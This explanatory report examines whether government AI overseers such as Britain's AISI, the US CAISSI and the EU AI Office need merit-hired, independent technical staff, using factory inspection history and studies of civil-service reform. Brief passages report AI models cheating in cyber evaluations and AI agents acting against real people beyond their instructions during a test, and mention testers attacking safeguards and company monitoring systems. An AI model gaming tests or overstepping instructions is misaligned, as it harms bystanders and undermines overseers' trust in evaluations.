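# Does government oversight of AI depend on independent, merit-hired technical staff?

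## What do AI overseers do, and what is meant by merit and independence?

Government AI overseers are public bodies that test the most capable AI models and check developers' claims about them. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The United States has CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before that. The European Union has the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. All three are only a few years old and need staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

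Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The factory inspectorate followed in 1833, with four inspectors.

The wording of the *Factories Act 1833* supports this. An Act of 1802 had told local magistrates to appoint two visitors a year for the mills in their county, neither of whom could be connected to those mills. In section 17 of the 1833 Act, Parliament conceded that this arrangement had not worked, and that mills had evaded the law partly because there were no officers whose "special Duty" was to enforce it. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, an Act of 1831 had limited the working day for under-18s to 12 hours, but it also had no enforcement procedure.

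The new inspectors could enter a working mill by day or night, question people there under oath, and order the owner to keep registers and send in information. In one inspector's report, excerpted on The National Archives website, boys at a firm named Taylor, Ibbotson & Co. said they had worked from six on a Friday morning until four on the Saturday, stopping only for meals and an hour at midnight. The inspector could hardly believe it, asked every boy the same questions, got the same answers, and then went to look at the firm's time book.

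Four people could not do this in 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded the new Act too. *Inspectors of Factories* shows that Horner, one of the inspectors, was still reporting evasion to the Home Secretary in January 1839, although he had four superintendents in a single district by then. The number of children in textile factories did fall from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the Act, according to the university wiki entry *Factory Acts*. New machinery could explain part of that fall, so it is weak evidence that inspection worked. The history supports Narayan's point that a law needs officers. It is much weaker evidence on how to choose them, because section 17 set no test or qualification for the four inspectors.

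### The tasks of an AI overseer

An AI overseer has to get access to a model, test it, assess its developer's claims, and then advise or order someone to act.

An overseer first needs access to the model. Before release only the developer has it, so the overseer must either negotiate for access or have a law that compels the company to provide it. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent recent weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models, and that AISI was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). CAISSI also works through agreements. Those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Diplomats and lawyers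 can negotiate access, but they need an engineer beside them who knows what to ask for, because a copy with its safeguards switched off, or permission to train the model further, can matter more than getting the model early.

Staff then carry out the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the steps. (Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.) Staff begin with a risk model, an account of the path from a capability to a harm, for example from skill at coding to an attack on critical infrastructure. They write tasks that match points on that path. In a typical cyber task, the model has to find a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer system. In an uplift study, testers compare how well people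 do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search. Specialists write the marking scheme, and another AI model often does the marking after staff have calibrated it against human experts' scores. Finally, staff compare the result with a baseline, which is how well either people or other leading models perform.

A poor tester can get a weak performance out of a strong model. Staff therefore work on elicitation, which includes writing better prompts, training the model further, building software tools around it, and finding ways past its safeguards. They must score the model on different tasks from the ones they used to tune these methods, or it will look better than it is. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports two newer problems: models cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations, and raising the limit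 on an agent's computing power changed the capability that the tests measured.

These tests have to be done quickly. In 2024 AISI planned for a light round of automated tests that would take one to two weeks, including the report. It also planned for a deep round with expert attackers and perhaps an uplift study, which could take several weeks. The work requires machine-learning engineers, specialists in biology, chemistry and cyber security, and people who can design experiments and interpret the statistics.

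The work also calls for security engineers, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) learned in 2026. During one of its cyber tests, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took sustained action against real people, well outside their instructions. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most of the work after tightening the agents' internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking the design of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

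Overseers have no settled manual for this work. A ten-member international network of institutes, which includes Britain, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on best practice only in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). CAISSI's guidance on uplift studies is still a draft, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISSI, is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

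Judging a developer's safety claims is harder to reduce to a procedure. A company may present a safety case, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. Suppose the company argues that a model is safe to release because it refuses to help with cyber attacks. The overseer has to find out whether the refusals withstand a determined attacker, whether the company's own test was hard, and what the argument leaves out. One AISI team already does something close to this when it attacks AI companies' internal monitoring systems to see how well they withstand it. This work requires expert judgement and the courage to report an unwelcome answer. In its 2024 account, AISI considered the science too young for an evaluator to certify that a model is safe. Without an agreed pass mark, two competent people can interpret the same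 results differently, which leaves room for someone to pressure them.

The overseer's last step is to give advice or issue an order. Advice requires people who can explain a technical finding to a minister without distorting it. An order also requires legal authority, lawyers, and evidence that will stand up in court.

### Bodies that test and bodies that can compel

AISI can only advise. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The government chose this approach from the start. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", but also that it should not rush to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood. Britain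 began by building the capacity to test models. Three years later, AISI was still not seeking to impose requirements on developers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

Members of Parliament have begun to question this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps that include the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. An inspector in 1833 had stronger powers of access to a mill than AISI has to an AI company's models.

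CAISSI is also a body that only tests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and help industry develop voluntary standards. The centre also speaks up for the industry it tests, since its mission includes serving as industry's main point of contact in the US government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

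The EU AI Office belongs to the other type. It alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). National authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

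Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill know that a harsh report could lose them access to the next model. Enforcers can use legal powers to insist on getting information, but only if someone in the office knows which documents to demand and can recognise an evasive reply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that effective governance of AI agents needs deep technical expertise and costly investment in institutions, and that governments currently struggle to provide either.

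### Merit, patronage and independence

A town with one food hygiene inspector is enough to explain the terms.

Merit recruitment means choosing officials by tested competence for the job rather than by political or personal ties. The town does this if it examines the applicants on food safety and appoints the one who does best. Patronage means giving or withholding public jobs based on political or personal loyalty, as when the mayor gives the job to a campaign helper without checking whether the helper can do it well.

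Tenure protection is a legal limit on dismissing officials for political reasons. It prevents a new mayor from firing a restaurant inspector for supporting the previous mayor, but the mayor can still fire an inspector who never visits a kitchen. Bureaucratic autonomy is an agency's freedom to decide how it carries out its mandate without case-by-case political direction. For example, the town council requires kitchens to be clean, and the inspector decides which ones to visit. An inspector can have a secure job but no autonomy if a councillor can have a friend's restaurant taken off the inspection list.

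Formal independence is written into law, while actual independence is judged by how the agency behaves. For example, a by-law may forbid councillors to interfere in food inspections, but the inspector may still fail every dirty kitchen every year except the one where the councillors eat.

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. An inspector who warns every restaurant the day before a visit is captured, even if no one paid a bribe. The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it oversees. For example, a chef from the largest restaurant in town might become the inspector, then return a few years later to run the restaurant's kitchen. The chef's experience helps in finding dirt, but ties to the restaurant are a reason to overlook it.

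The factory inspectorate met these terms only in part. The national government appointed the inspectors to reduce local influence on them, according to EBSCO's *Factory Act*. But under the *Factories Act 1833* they served "during His Majesty's Pleasure", so they had no tenure protection.

In 1854 two British officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, recommended that the civil service hire through open competitive examinations instead of personal connections. The US Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883, less than two years after a man who had failed to get a government job assassinated President James Garfield. The act introduced examinations for some federal jobs, and economists have used its gradual extension to more jobs to measure the effects of merit hiring. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber turned such practices into a general model of bureaucracy,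 in which officials have proven technical qualifications, a fixed salary and a career, and owe their duty to the office instead of a patron.

### Four claims to test

The idea that AI oversight depends on independent, merit-hired technical staff combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Merit hiring raises competence. If it does, agencies that examine their applicants should do better work than agencies that hire through connections. The difficulty is that a well-run country may hire on merit and regulate well for some third reason, such as wealth.
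2. Pay decides who applies and who stays. Vacancies and resignations should then rise with the gap between public and private salaries. A sense of mission, or early access to the newest models, might make up for some of the money.
3. Protection from politicians preserves honest findings. The cases to look for are those in which experts reached a conclusion that ministers disliked. Against this claim stands the worry that officials who are hard to dismiss will stop making an effort, or stop answering to the government that voters elected.
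4. Distance from industry preserves honest findings too. Officials who came from a company, or hope to join one, should then reach softer conclusions about it than their colleagues do. Yet many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at an AI company, and a strict rule against hiring them could leave an overseer honest and unable to do the tests.

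## Do countries that recruit officials on merit regulate better?

Countries that recruit officials on merit tend to score higher for regulation, even after researchers account for national wealth. This somewhat supports the claim that merit hiring raises competence. But most of the scores come from opinions about whether a country's rules suit business, so a high score is poor evidence that its officials could find a fault in a new drug or an AI model.

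The studies use regression, a statistical method that compares countries that hire differently but are alike in other ways, such as income per head. Researchers choose these other factors, which are called controls. Regression produces a coefficient, which is how much higher a country scores for each extra point of merit hiring. Researchers call a coefficient significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

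### The first survey, of 35 developing countries

Rauch and Evans knew of no comparable data on how governments hire, so they collected their own for *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (1999). They sent questionnaires to 231 experts and received 126 complete replies, covering 35 countries between 1970 and 1990. At least three experts replied for 32 of the countries.

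The experts answered for roughly the top 500 officials in each country's main economic agencies, such as the finance ministry. The merit score combines two of their answers, the proportion of these officials who entered through a formal examination and the proportion of the rest who had a university degree. Each answer fell into one of four bands, from under 30% to over 90%, and the score is the average of the two, scaled from 0 to 1. A hypothetical country where 60–90% of officials had passed an examination, but under 30% of the rest had degrees, would score 0.33.

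Rauch and Evans then compared the merit score with five ratings of government performance that consultancies sold to international investors. They controlled for income per head, and for education where it made a difference, but found that ethnic diversity made no difference.

Merit hiring was associated with higher scores on all five ratings, but only three of the associations were statistically significant. A country one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on merit hiring scored about half a standard deviation higher for the speed of its civil service and for "bureaucratic quality", and about a third of a standard deviation higher for freedom from corruption. The result for bureaucratic quality is partly true by definition, because raters gave a country credit for having an established way of recruiting and training officials.

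The results were not significant for two of the five ratings, a second measure of corruption and a measure of red tape. The red tape rating is the closest of the five to regulation, so this study does not show that merit hiring improves regulation. It does not show the opposite either, because the raters gave countries lower scores for regulating more.

The result for speed is also fragile. Only 26 countries were rated for speed, and merit hiring was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for a general difference between East Asia and everywhere else. Singapore, South Korea and their neighbours hired on merit and had fast civil services, but other things they had in common could also explain the speed. The corruption result held up under the same check.

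Rauch and Evans also found that higher pay relative to the private sector was associated with a faster civil service. The effect was 0.62 of a standard deviation, larger than the effect of merit. But pay had no significant effect on either corruption rating, and they concluded that its importance was unclear. Internal promotion and job stability seemed to help when tested alone, but neither had a significant effect once merit was included in the same regression.

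In *Bureaucracy and Growth*, Evans and Rauch (1999) used the same survey to study economic growth. They combined ten questions into a scale of how closely a country's agencies matched Weber's model of bureaucracy. Only two of the questions were about examinations, and most of the others were about careers and pay. Countries one standard deviation higher on the scale grew 0.6 standard deviations faster over 20 years, after controls for earlier income and schooling. Allowing for the four fastest-growing East Asian economies reduced the figure to about 0.25, which was still statistically significant. The study measured growth rather than the quality of regulation, and its scale does not separate the effect of merit hiring from that of secure, well-paid careers.

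Other researchers have reused the data. *Bureaucratic Effects*, for example, found a strong relationship between the scale and poverty reduction in 29 countries, but this is not independent support because it depends on the same questionnaires. Court, Kristen and Weder collected new data from African countries for *Bureaucratic Structure and Performance* and found large differences between the countries in how bureaucracies were organised and how well they performed.

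In *The merit of meritocratization* (2012), Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell tried to separate the effects of merit recruitment, competitive pay, career stability and internal promotion on corruption. Merit recruitment was associated with less corruption, while the other three had no significant effect. This matches what Rauch and Evans found about corruption. But regulators can also fail without being corrupt, for example when an inspector misses a fault.

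### Merit and regulatory quality

In *Bureaucratic Structure, Regulatory Quality, and Entrepreneurship in a Comparative Perspective*, Nistotskaya and Cingolani (2015) directly tested whether countries that recruit officials on merit regulate better. Their measure of merit comes from a University of Gothenburg survey in which 1,053 experts assessed 135 countries. The experts rated how often applicants' skills and merits decide who gets a public sector job, on a seven-point scale from "hardly ever" to "almost always". Only 107 countries had at least three experts, the minimum for inclusion, and missing data on other variables reduced the sample further.

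Their main outcome was the World Bank's regulatory quality index, which scores countries from about −2.5 to 2.5 on perceptions of how far policy and regulation support private business. They added controls in three steps.

| Controls | Countries | Change in the index for one more point of merit |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the economy | 87 | 0.33 |
| As above, plus checks on the executive, common-law tradition and size of government | 85 | 0.30 |
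| As above, plus income in 1970 and recent growth | 61 | 0.23 |

All three coefficients were significant at the 1% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a coefficient this large less than 1% of the time. The effect is modest. Two countries two points apart on the merit scale, a large gap in hiring practice, would differ by a little under half a point on the index.

Wealth may not explain all of the fall from 0.30 to 0.23, because 24 countries dropped out at that step. Some of the fall may come from comparing a different set of countries.

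Nistotskaya and Cingolani repeated the test with the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which compared countries on how easy it was to start and run a local firm. With one control, an extra point of merit was associated with a ranking about 15 places higher. With all the controls, the difference fell to between seven and eight places. That result was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers accept. Countries with more merit hiring also registered more new firms, even after controlling for their place in the ranking.

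### Tenure protection

Nistotskaya and Cingolani wanted to follow countries over time as well, but nobody had historical data on merit hiring. They studied tenure protection instead, using one official in each country, the governor of the central bank. Governors usually have fixed terms, and most early departures are political. For the previous 20 years, the researchers calculated:

tenure score = (full terms − early departures) ÷ (1 + full terms + early departures)

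In a hypothetical country where three governors served full terms and one left early, the score would be (3 − 1) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.4. If three had left early and one had served a full term, it would be −0.4.

The researchers then compared each country with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its legal tradition. Tenure alone had no significant effect on regulatory quality across 116 countries (a coefficient of 0.05). When the researchers controlled for the size of government, the coefficient rose to 0.22 and became highly significant, and it stayed at that level with every control they added later.

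Nistotskaya and Cingolani attribute the jump to a close link between tenure and the size of government. This is hard to accept because the size of government had a coefficient of about zero, and adding a control with no effect of its own should barely change the result for tenure. A more likely cause is that 505 of the 1,306 observations dropped out of the regression at the same step, so the finding may hold only for the countries and years that remained.

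Even at face value, 0.22 is small. If central bank governors in the invented country above served full terms instead of leaving early, its regulatory quality would rise by less than 0.2. Governors are also more prominent than most safety inspectors, and the researchers call it a strong assumption that a governor's job security represents that of other officials. The study is at best weak evidence that tenure protection helps regulators.

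In this part of the study, tenure protection was also associated with more new firms, but regulatory quality had no significant effect on them. That does not fit well with the claim about competence, which suggests that protected officials encourage new firms by writing better rules. Nistotskaya and Cingolani think that protected officials also reassure investors, who see that a politician cannot easily use the bureaucracy to favour friends. If so, the benefit comes from fairness as well as skill.

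### Competence and impartiality

Merit hiring could improve an agency that oversees AI in two ways. It could make staff more competent, so they can find out that a model is dangerous, and more impartial, so they will report the danger even when a minister or a company would prefer them not to.

Kolvani and Nistotskaya (2025), in *On mechanisms of meritocratic recruitment*, explain how merit recruitment would make officials more competent and more impartial. A public vacancy notice attracts more applicants, criteria fixed in advance make comparing them fairer, and a panel corrects for one person's bias. Merit recruitment also makes officials less dependent on politicians. An official who got the job from a politician is personally indebted to that politician, who can often take the job away, whereas no single politician can claim credit for appointing someone who won an open competition.

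Nistotskaya and Cingolani cite the Keating scandal, in which five US senators pressed for special treatment for a major donor's business. Four fairly junior civil servants resisted them by pointing to standard procedures. Officials who owed their jobs to those senators would have found this much harder.

To separate the two routes, Kolvani and Nistotskaya used mediation analysis. This method splits the effect of one thing on another into the part that passes through a middle step and the part that does not. With one middle step, the formula is:

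total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here *a* is the effect of merit hiring on the middle step, and *b* is the effect of the middle step on the outcome. The direct effect is the part of merit hiring's effect on the outcome that doesn't pass through the middle step. With two middle steps, the formula has two products, a₁ × b₁ and a₂ × b₂.

**Example – two routes from merit hiring to new firms (invented figures)**

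A one-point rise in a country's merit score raises its officials' competence score by 2 points (a₁ = 2). Each point of competence leads to 3 more new firms per 100,000 adults (b₁ = 3), so the one-point rise adds 2 × 3 = 6 new firms per 100,000 adults through competence.

Merit hiring also makes officials 1 point more impartial (a₂ = 1). Each point of impartiality adds 4 firms (b₂ = 4), so this route adds 1 × 4 = 4 firms. Merit hiring adds 1 more firm through unmeasured routes.

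The total effect is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 firms.

The weak point of the method is *b*. If rich countries have both more competent officials and more new firms, and wealth accounts for 2 of the 3 firms in b₁, then the competence route accounts for only 2 × 1 = 2 firms, and wealth accounts for the other 4. Controlling for income reduces this problem, but removes it only if the controls capture everything that affects both competence and the number of new firms.

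Kolvani and Nistotskaya applied the method to 137 countries from 2006 to 2019, with almost 1,500 yearly observations. The outcome they studied was the number of newly registered companies per 1,000 adults. They took the merit and impartiality scores from V-Dem, a data set of expert judgements about democracy and government. Their controls included income, growth, unemployment, democracy, the security of property rights and the size of government.

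Merit hiring had statistically significant effects through both competence and impartiality. The effect through impartiality was larger, but with the full controls the difference could have been due to chance. The direct effect was not significant, which suggests that most of the benefit passes through these two routes, though it could also mean that other routes cancel each other out. The total effect of merit hiring was significant only at the 10% level once the controls were included.

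The competence route was not statistically significant in some of the checks. It lost significance when the researchers controlled for education and the size of the urban population. It was also not significant when they kept those controls and replaced the V-Dem scores with scores from the Gothenburg survey, although that test had only 163 observations. The impartiality route remained significant at the 10% level after the change of survey.

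This does not show that impartiality matters more than competence, because the researchers measured competence by the number of steps, the time and the cost involved in registering a company. If a parliament abolished the registration fee, its officials would appear more competent even if their abilities had not changed. The merit and impartiality scores, by contrast, both come from V-Dem's experts. An expert with a good general opinion of a country might rate it too highly on both, which would make the impartiality route look stronger than it is.

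### Could something else explain the link?

The same problem affects most of this research. An expert who thinks a country is well run may rate both its hiring and its regulation highly without looking closely at either. Evans and Rauch worried about this bias in the ratings sold to investors, because the raters knew which economies were growing. They tried to avoid it in their own survey by asking for facts, such as the share of officials who had passed an exam, rather than ratings of quality.

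The Gothenburg merit scores are based on experts' judgements, and only 30–39% of the experts the university approached replied. The scores agree fairly well with those of Rauch and Evans in the 26 countries both surveys cover (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less well with another organisation's measure of how established the civil service is (0.31 across 91 countries).

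Good government may also lead to merit hiring, since a government that already works well may find it easier to run honest examinations. Rauch and Evans reasonably answer that, according to their experts, the hiring systems had mostly been in place for some time, while four of the five ratings date from the 1980s. The main study of regulation has no such gap between its hiring data and its outcomes, since the Gothenburg survey ran from 2008 to 2011 and the regulatory quality scores are for 2010 and 2011.

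Wealth is the most obvious common cause, and the researchers dealt with it fairly well. Among the 35 developing countries, Evans and Rauch found almost no correlation (0.05) between a country's initial income and how closely its agencies matched Weber's model. Some poor countries had professional bureaucracies. Nistotskaya and Cingolani controlled for income in 1970, and merit recruitment was still statistically significant.

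The rule of law is harder to exclude as an explanation. Strong courts could stop ministers from giving jobs to their friends, and could separately make regulation fairer and more predictable. Nistotskaya and Cingolani controlled for checks on the executive and for a common-law tradition, but not for how well the courts work. Kolvani and Nistotskaya controlled for property rights and democracy, and the total effect they found was only weakly significant.

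Merit hiring and tenure protection also tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.73 in a 2021 survey that Kolvani and Nistotskaya cite. Nistotskaya and Cingolani lacked the data to test both at once, so the apparent benefit of merit hiring may come partly from job security. This matters to a government that plans to hire AI experts by open competition but wants to keep the power to dismiss them.

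Finally, these scores describe whole countries. The Gothenburg question covers the public sector in general, so it does not separate regulators from other state employees. Rauch and Evans studied a few economic agencies, and warned that these might be "pockets of efficiency" in a weaker state. A new AI oversight body could be such a pocket, or it could hire badly in a country that usually hires well.

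Together, the studies provide reasonable evidence that merit hiring reduces corruption. The evidence that it improves regulation is weaker, but the effect is still plausible because the result held across 61 countries with the full set of controls. The evidence on tenure is too fragile to rely on.

### Business-friendly rules and safety rules

A more basic problem with applying this evidence to safety regulators is that the regulatory quality index measures perceptions of a government's ability to make and carry out policies that "permit and promote private sector development", not whether inspectors find defects or whether fewer people die. *Developing Knowledge States* (2015), a study of official statistics in developing countries, lists price controls, bank supervision and foreign trade among the things experts consider.

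A good safety regulator may lower its country's score. In one hypothetical country, a company can sell a new medical device the day after filling in a form. In another, engineers test the device for six months and reject one in ten. Business people might well prefer the first country's rules, though patients have good reason to prefer the second's. Mill owners in 1833 would probably have given Britain a lower score for sending inspectors to question their workers and demand their registers.

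The difficulty is greater with measures of how easy it is to start a firm, because fewer steps always count as better, whatever the steps are for. That makes sense for registering a company, where delay rarely protects anyone, but not for overseeing AI, where the overseer's job is to add a step before release and sometimes to recommend against it.

The index partly measures whether rules are clear and whether officials apply them the same way to everyone, which helps honest companies and makes a safety regulator more effective. But a high score is not a general sign of technical skill in government. *Developing Knowledge States* predicted that countries with better scores would also produce better official statistics, which require trained specialists, but found a slightly negative coefficient that was not significant.

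### What the 2026 assessment of AI governance counts

None of these cross-country studies covers AI oversight. Their most recent data are from 2019, before Britain, the United States or the EU had set up an AI overseer. There are also too few overseers for a regression on them to be of much value.

The closest thing to a cross-country data set on the subject is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, written for the World Internet Conference and released in November 2026. It assessed how prepared 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and contributors to the assessment included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The assessment used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped under 22 headings, and gave each country a grade from S (the highest) to D under each heading.

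Most of the questions are about whether something exists, such as a national AI safety institute or an equivalent, a permanent body or dedicated post for AI governance, or a dedicated budget that the government has published. Seven of the 24 countries received one of the top two grades for organisation and resources.

None of the 130 questions is about how an overseer selects its staff, what qualifications they have, how their pay compares with industry's, or whether a minister can dismiss them. The closest questions are about training, such as whether civil servants have an AI training programme, but even training is not required for the top grade on organisation and resources. A government could staff a well-funded institute with a minister's friends without lowering its grades under that heading.

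The grades for testing have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether a government has its own specialists. Fewer than 40% of the countries received one of the top two grades for adversarial testing, system-level evaluation and safety audits. The researchers attribute the uneven progress partly to the need for specialist teams, but they did not count the specialists. They also accepted published tests from any domestic institution, and their sources included companies' own reports on their models. A country that is home to a large AI company could therefore do well even if nobody in its government could check the company's results.

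The gap would be easy to fill, since Rauch and Evans based their merit score on just two questions. A future assessment could ask what proportion of an overseer's technical staff passed a test of the work before being hired, and how many of them left in the past year. Some governments might refuse to answer, but the researchers already record a "No" where they cannot find public evidence.

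## What changes when merit hiring replaces patronage?

When governments replaced patronage with merit hiring, staff usually stayed longer. The work improved in some offices, but in others better-qualified staff made no measurable difference. The studies behind these findings compare officials within one state, either before and after a reform or with and without one. Because the offices share national laws and courts, this design rules out several rival explanations that weaken comparisons between countries.

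### Two tests of the Pendleton Act

Before 1883, the party that won the US presidency could hand out almost every federal job. Postal clerks and customs officers owed their posts to party bosses, paid part of their salaries to the party, and often lost their jobs when the party lost power. The Pendleton Act first required post offices and customs districts with at least 50 employees to fill certain jobs by open examination, while smaller ones could still hire the old way.

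To compare the two groups, researchers use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the reform = change in reformed offices − change in unreformed offices

**Example – misdirected letters (invented figures)**

A large city's post office misdirects 50 letters in every 10,000 before a reform and 42 after it. Over the same years, the rate in a smaller city with no reform rises from 30 to 32.

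The change in the large city is 42 − 50 = −8. The change in the smaller city is 32 − 30 = +2. The estimated effect of the reform is −8 − 2 = −10 letters in every 10,000.

The reform would look harmful if we compared the two cities only afterward, because 42 is more than 32, and looking at the large city alone would hide the rise in errors elsewhere.

The method assumes that errors in both cities would have changed by the same amount without the reform. If the large city also gained a railway line that cut its errors by 4, the reform itself cut them by only 6.

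*Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) applied the method to post offices in 2,319 cities. The Act covered 23 large cities in 1883, and a presidential order added 556 more in 1893. Delivery errors in the reformed cities fell by 15–20% compared with the others. Clerks in a separate branch, the Railway Mail Service, recorded these errors, so the local offices could not hide them. In the cities with home delivery, where better records exist, each carrier handled 8–10% more mail after the first wave of reform, and the cost per item fell by 10–12%.

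To check whether the large cities might have been improving anyway, Aneja and Xu looked at the years before the reform and found that errors had followed similar trends in both groups. The two waves, ten years apart, also produced similar results, so some other event is unlikely to explain both.

There was little sign that the exams selected better people, though that would be the natural explanation. Five years after the reform, patronage appointees still made up half the staff of the average reformed office. New recruits were also similar to earlier ones in age, literacy and background. These are crude measures of ability, so better selection may have helped a little.

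The reform had a much larger effect on turnover, cutting the share of postal staff who left each year by 4.5 to 5 percentage points, from about 18%. The drop came in presidential election years, when parties had been removing each other's supporters, and delivery also improved most in those years. Staff hired through patronage became as likely to stay as those who had passed an exam. According to the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), the researchers had first expected merit selection to explain the gains.

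Customs work was more like AI oversight. Officers had to weigh shipments, estimate the market value of foreign goods and decide which tariff applied, while importers had good reasons to mislead them. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) compared the 11 customs districts that had to use exams with smaller districts that did not, from the 1870s to 1893.

In customs, the exams changed who got the jobs. New recruits to the examined posts were 9 percentage points more likely to have come from a profession such as law or accountancy, a large rise given that fewer than 10% had before. They were also 11 points less likely to have come from unskilled work. The share of staff who left within two years fell by 12.6 points; in the unreformed districts, that share was 47%.

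Yet the reformed districts did not collect significantly more revenue per dollar spent, even when Moreira and Pérez extended the data to 1903. With only 11 reformed districts, the estimates are imprecise. They rule out a rise in revenue of more than 21%, but a rise of 10% could have gone undetected.

Moreira and Pérez attribute part of this to gaps in the reform. Jobs that paid less than $900 a year needed no exam, so customs chiefs hired more people into them. The share of staff in exempt jobs rose by 18 percentage points, from less than 15% before the reform. These recruits had weaker backgrounds and may have displaced skilled staff. The number of employees in examined jobs fell by about 20%, though this could be due to chance.

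The chiefs, called collectors, were still political appointees. To test whether collectors mattered, Moreira and Pérez studied 33 who died in office. A district's spending changed more than usual around these deaths, which suggests that collectors did matter. The evidence that they affected revenue per dollar spent was weaker.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Aneja and Xu point out that their estimate falls within the range of effects that the customs study could not rule out. The post offices also had no exempt clerks or carriers, so local politicians could not get around the exams in the same way.

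The two measures of performance also differ. A clerk who learns the mail routes will make fewer errors, but customs revenue also depends on how much trade passes through the port. An officer who applies the tariff correctly may collect less. The customs service could therefore have improved in ways its accounts did not show.

The researchers disagree about what the Act did for existing staff. Aneja and Xu say it protected them from arbitrary dismissal. Moreira and Pérez stress that it gave nobody tenure, and quote the Civil Service Commission's view in 1883 that the power to remove staff for partisan reasons "remains unchanged". If Moreira and Pérez are right, turnover fell because politicians had less to gain from firing people. A party boss who dismissed a clerk could no longer give the job to a friend, because the replacement had to be one of the top four scorers in an open exam.

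An exam can therefore protect serving staff even if the law doesn't, which makes merit hiring and job security hard to separate here too.

### Who gets the job under patronage

The customs study suggests that patronage had brought in less qualified people. Better evidence comes from Brazil. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) follows about two million people who had run for local councils or donated to campaigns. Brazil fills about 70% of its public jobs by competitive exam, but mayors have more freedom over temporary jobs and certain managerial and assistant posts.

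One study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold, in this case winning an election. Luck plays a large part when a mayor wins by a very small margin, so the winner's supporters should be similar to the loser's. In these close races, 22.5% of the loser's supporters held a public job. The share was 10.5 percentage points higher among the winner's supporters, an increase of almost half. Most of the extra jobs did not require an exam.

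The least competent supporters gained the most, whether competence was measured by the education needed for the job, earlier private-sector pay, or pay compared with similar people in similar work.

Colonnelli and colleagues tested two good reasons mayors might have for hiring supporters, shared goals and private knowledge of who works hard. People who had only recently switched to the winning party benefited about as much as loyal members, which is hard to explain by shared goals. Supporters also lost their jobs as soon as the party lost power. Private knowledge doesn't easily explain this, because by then their employers had had years to see how good they were.

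These results cover candidates and donors, to whom a mayor may owe the most. Colonnelli and colleagues note that another study, of ordinary party members, found no significant evidence of worse selection. Their own study measured qualifications rather than job performance.

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) found that US federal programmes run by senior career managers scored significantly higher on planning, design, financial oversight and results than those run by political appointees, even though the appointees were better educated on average. George W. Bush's administration had given the programmes these scores for how well they were run. The study covered more than 600 programmes and 242 managers, three-quarters of them political appointees. This account of the study comes from Good Authority, a political science site.

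Nextgov's *Princeton study says federal careerists make better managers* (2005), a report on an earlier version of the study, attributed the career managers' advantage to experience in the agency and long service in government. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012), a follow-up on 1,016 programmes, found that those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career officials.

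This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Pendleton Act, because nobody assigned managers to programmes by an arbitrary rule. A president might send trusted appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, or to ones the president would be happy to see fail. *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"* (Lewis, 2011) discusses both problems. The scores probably were not biased against the appointees, since their own administration did the scoring.

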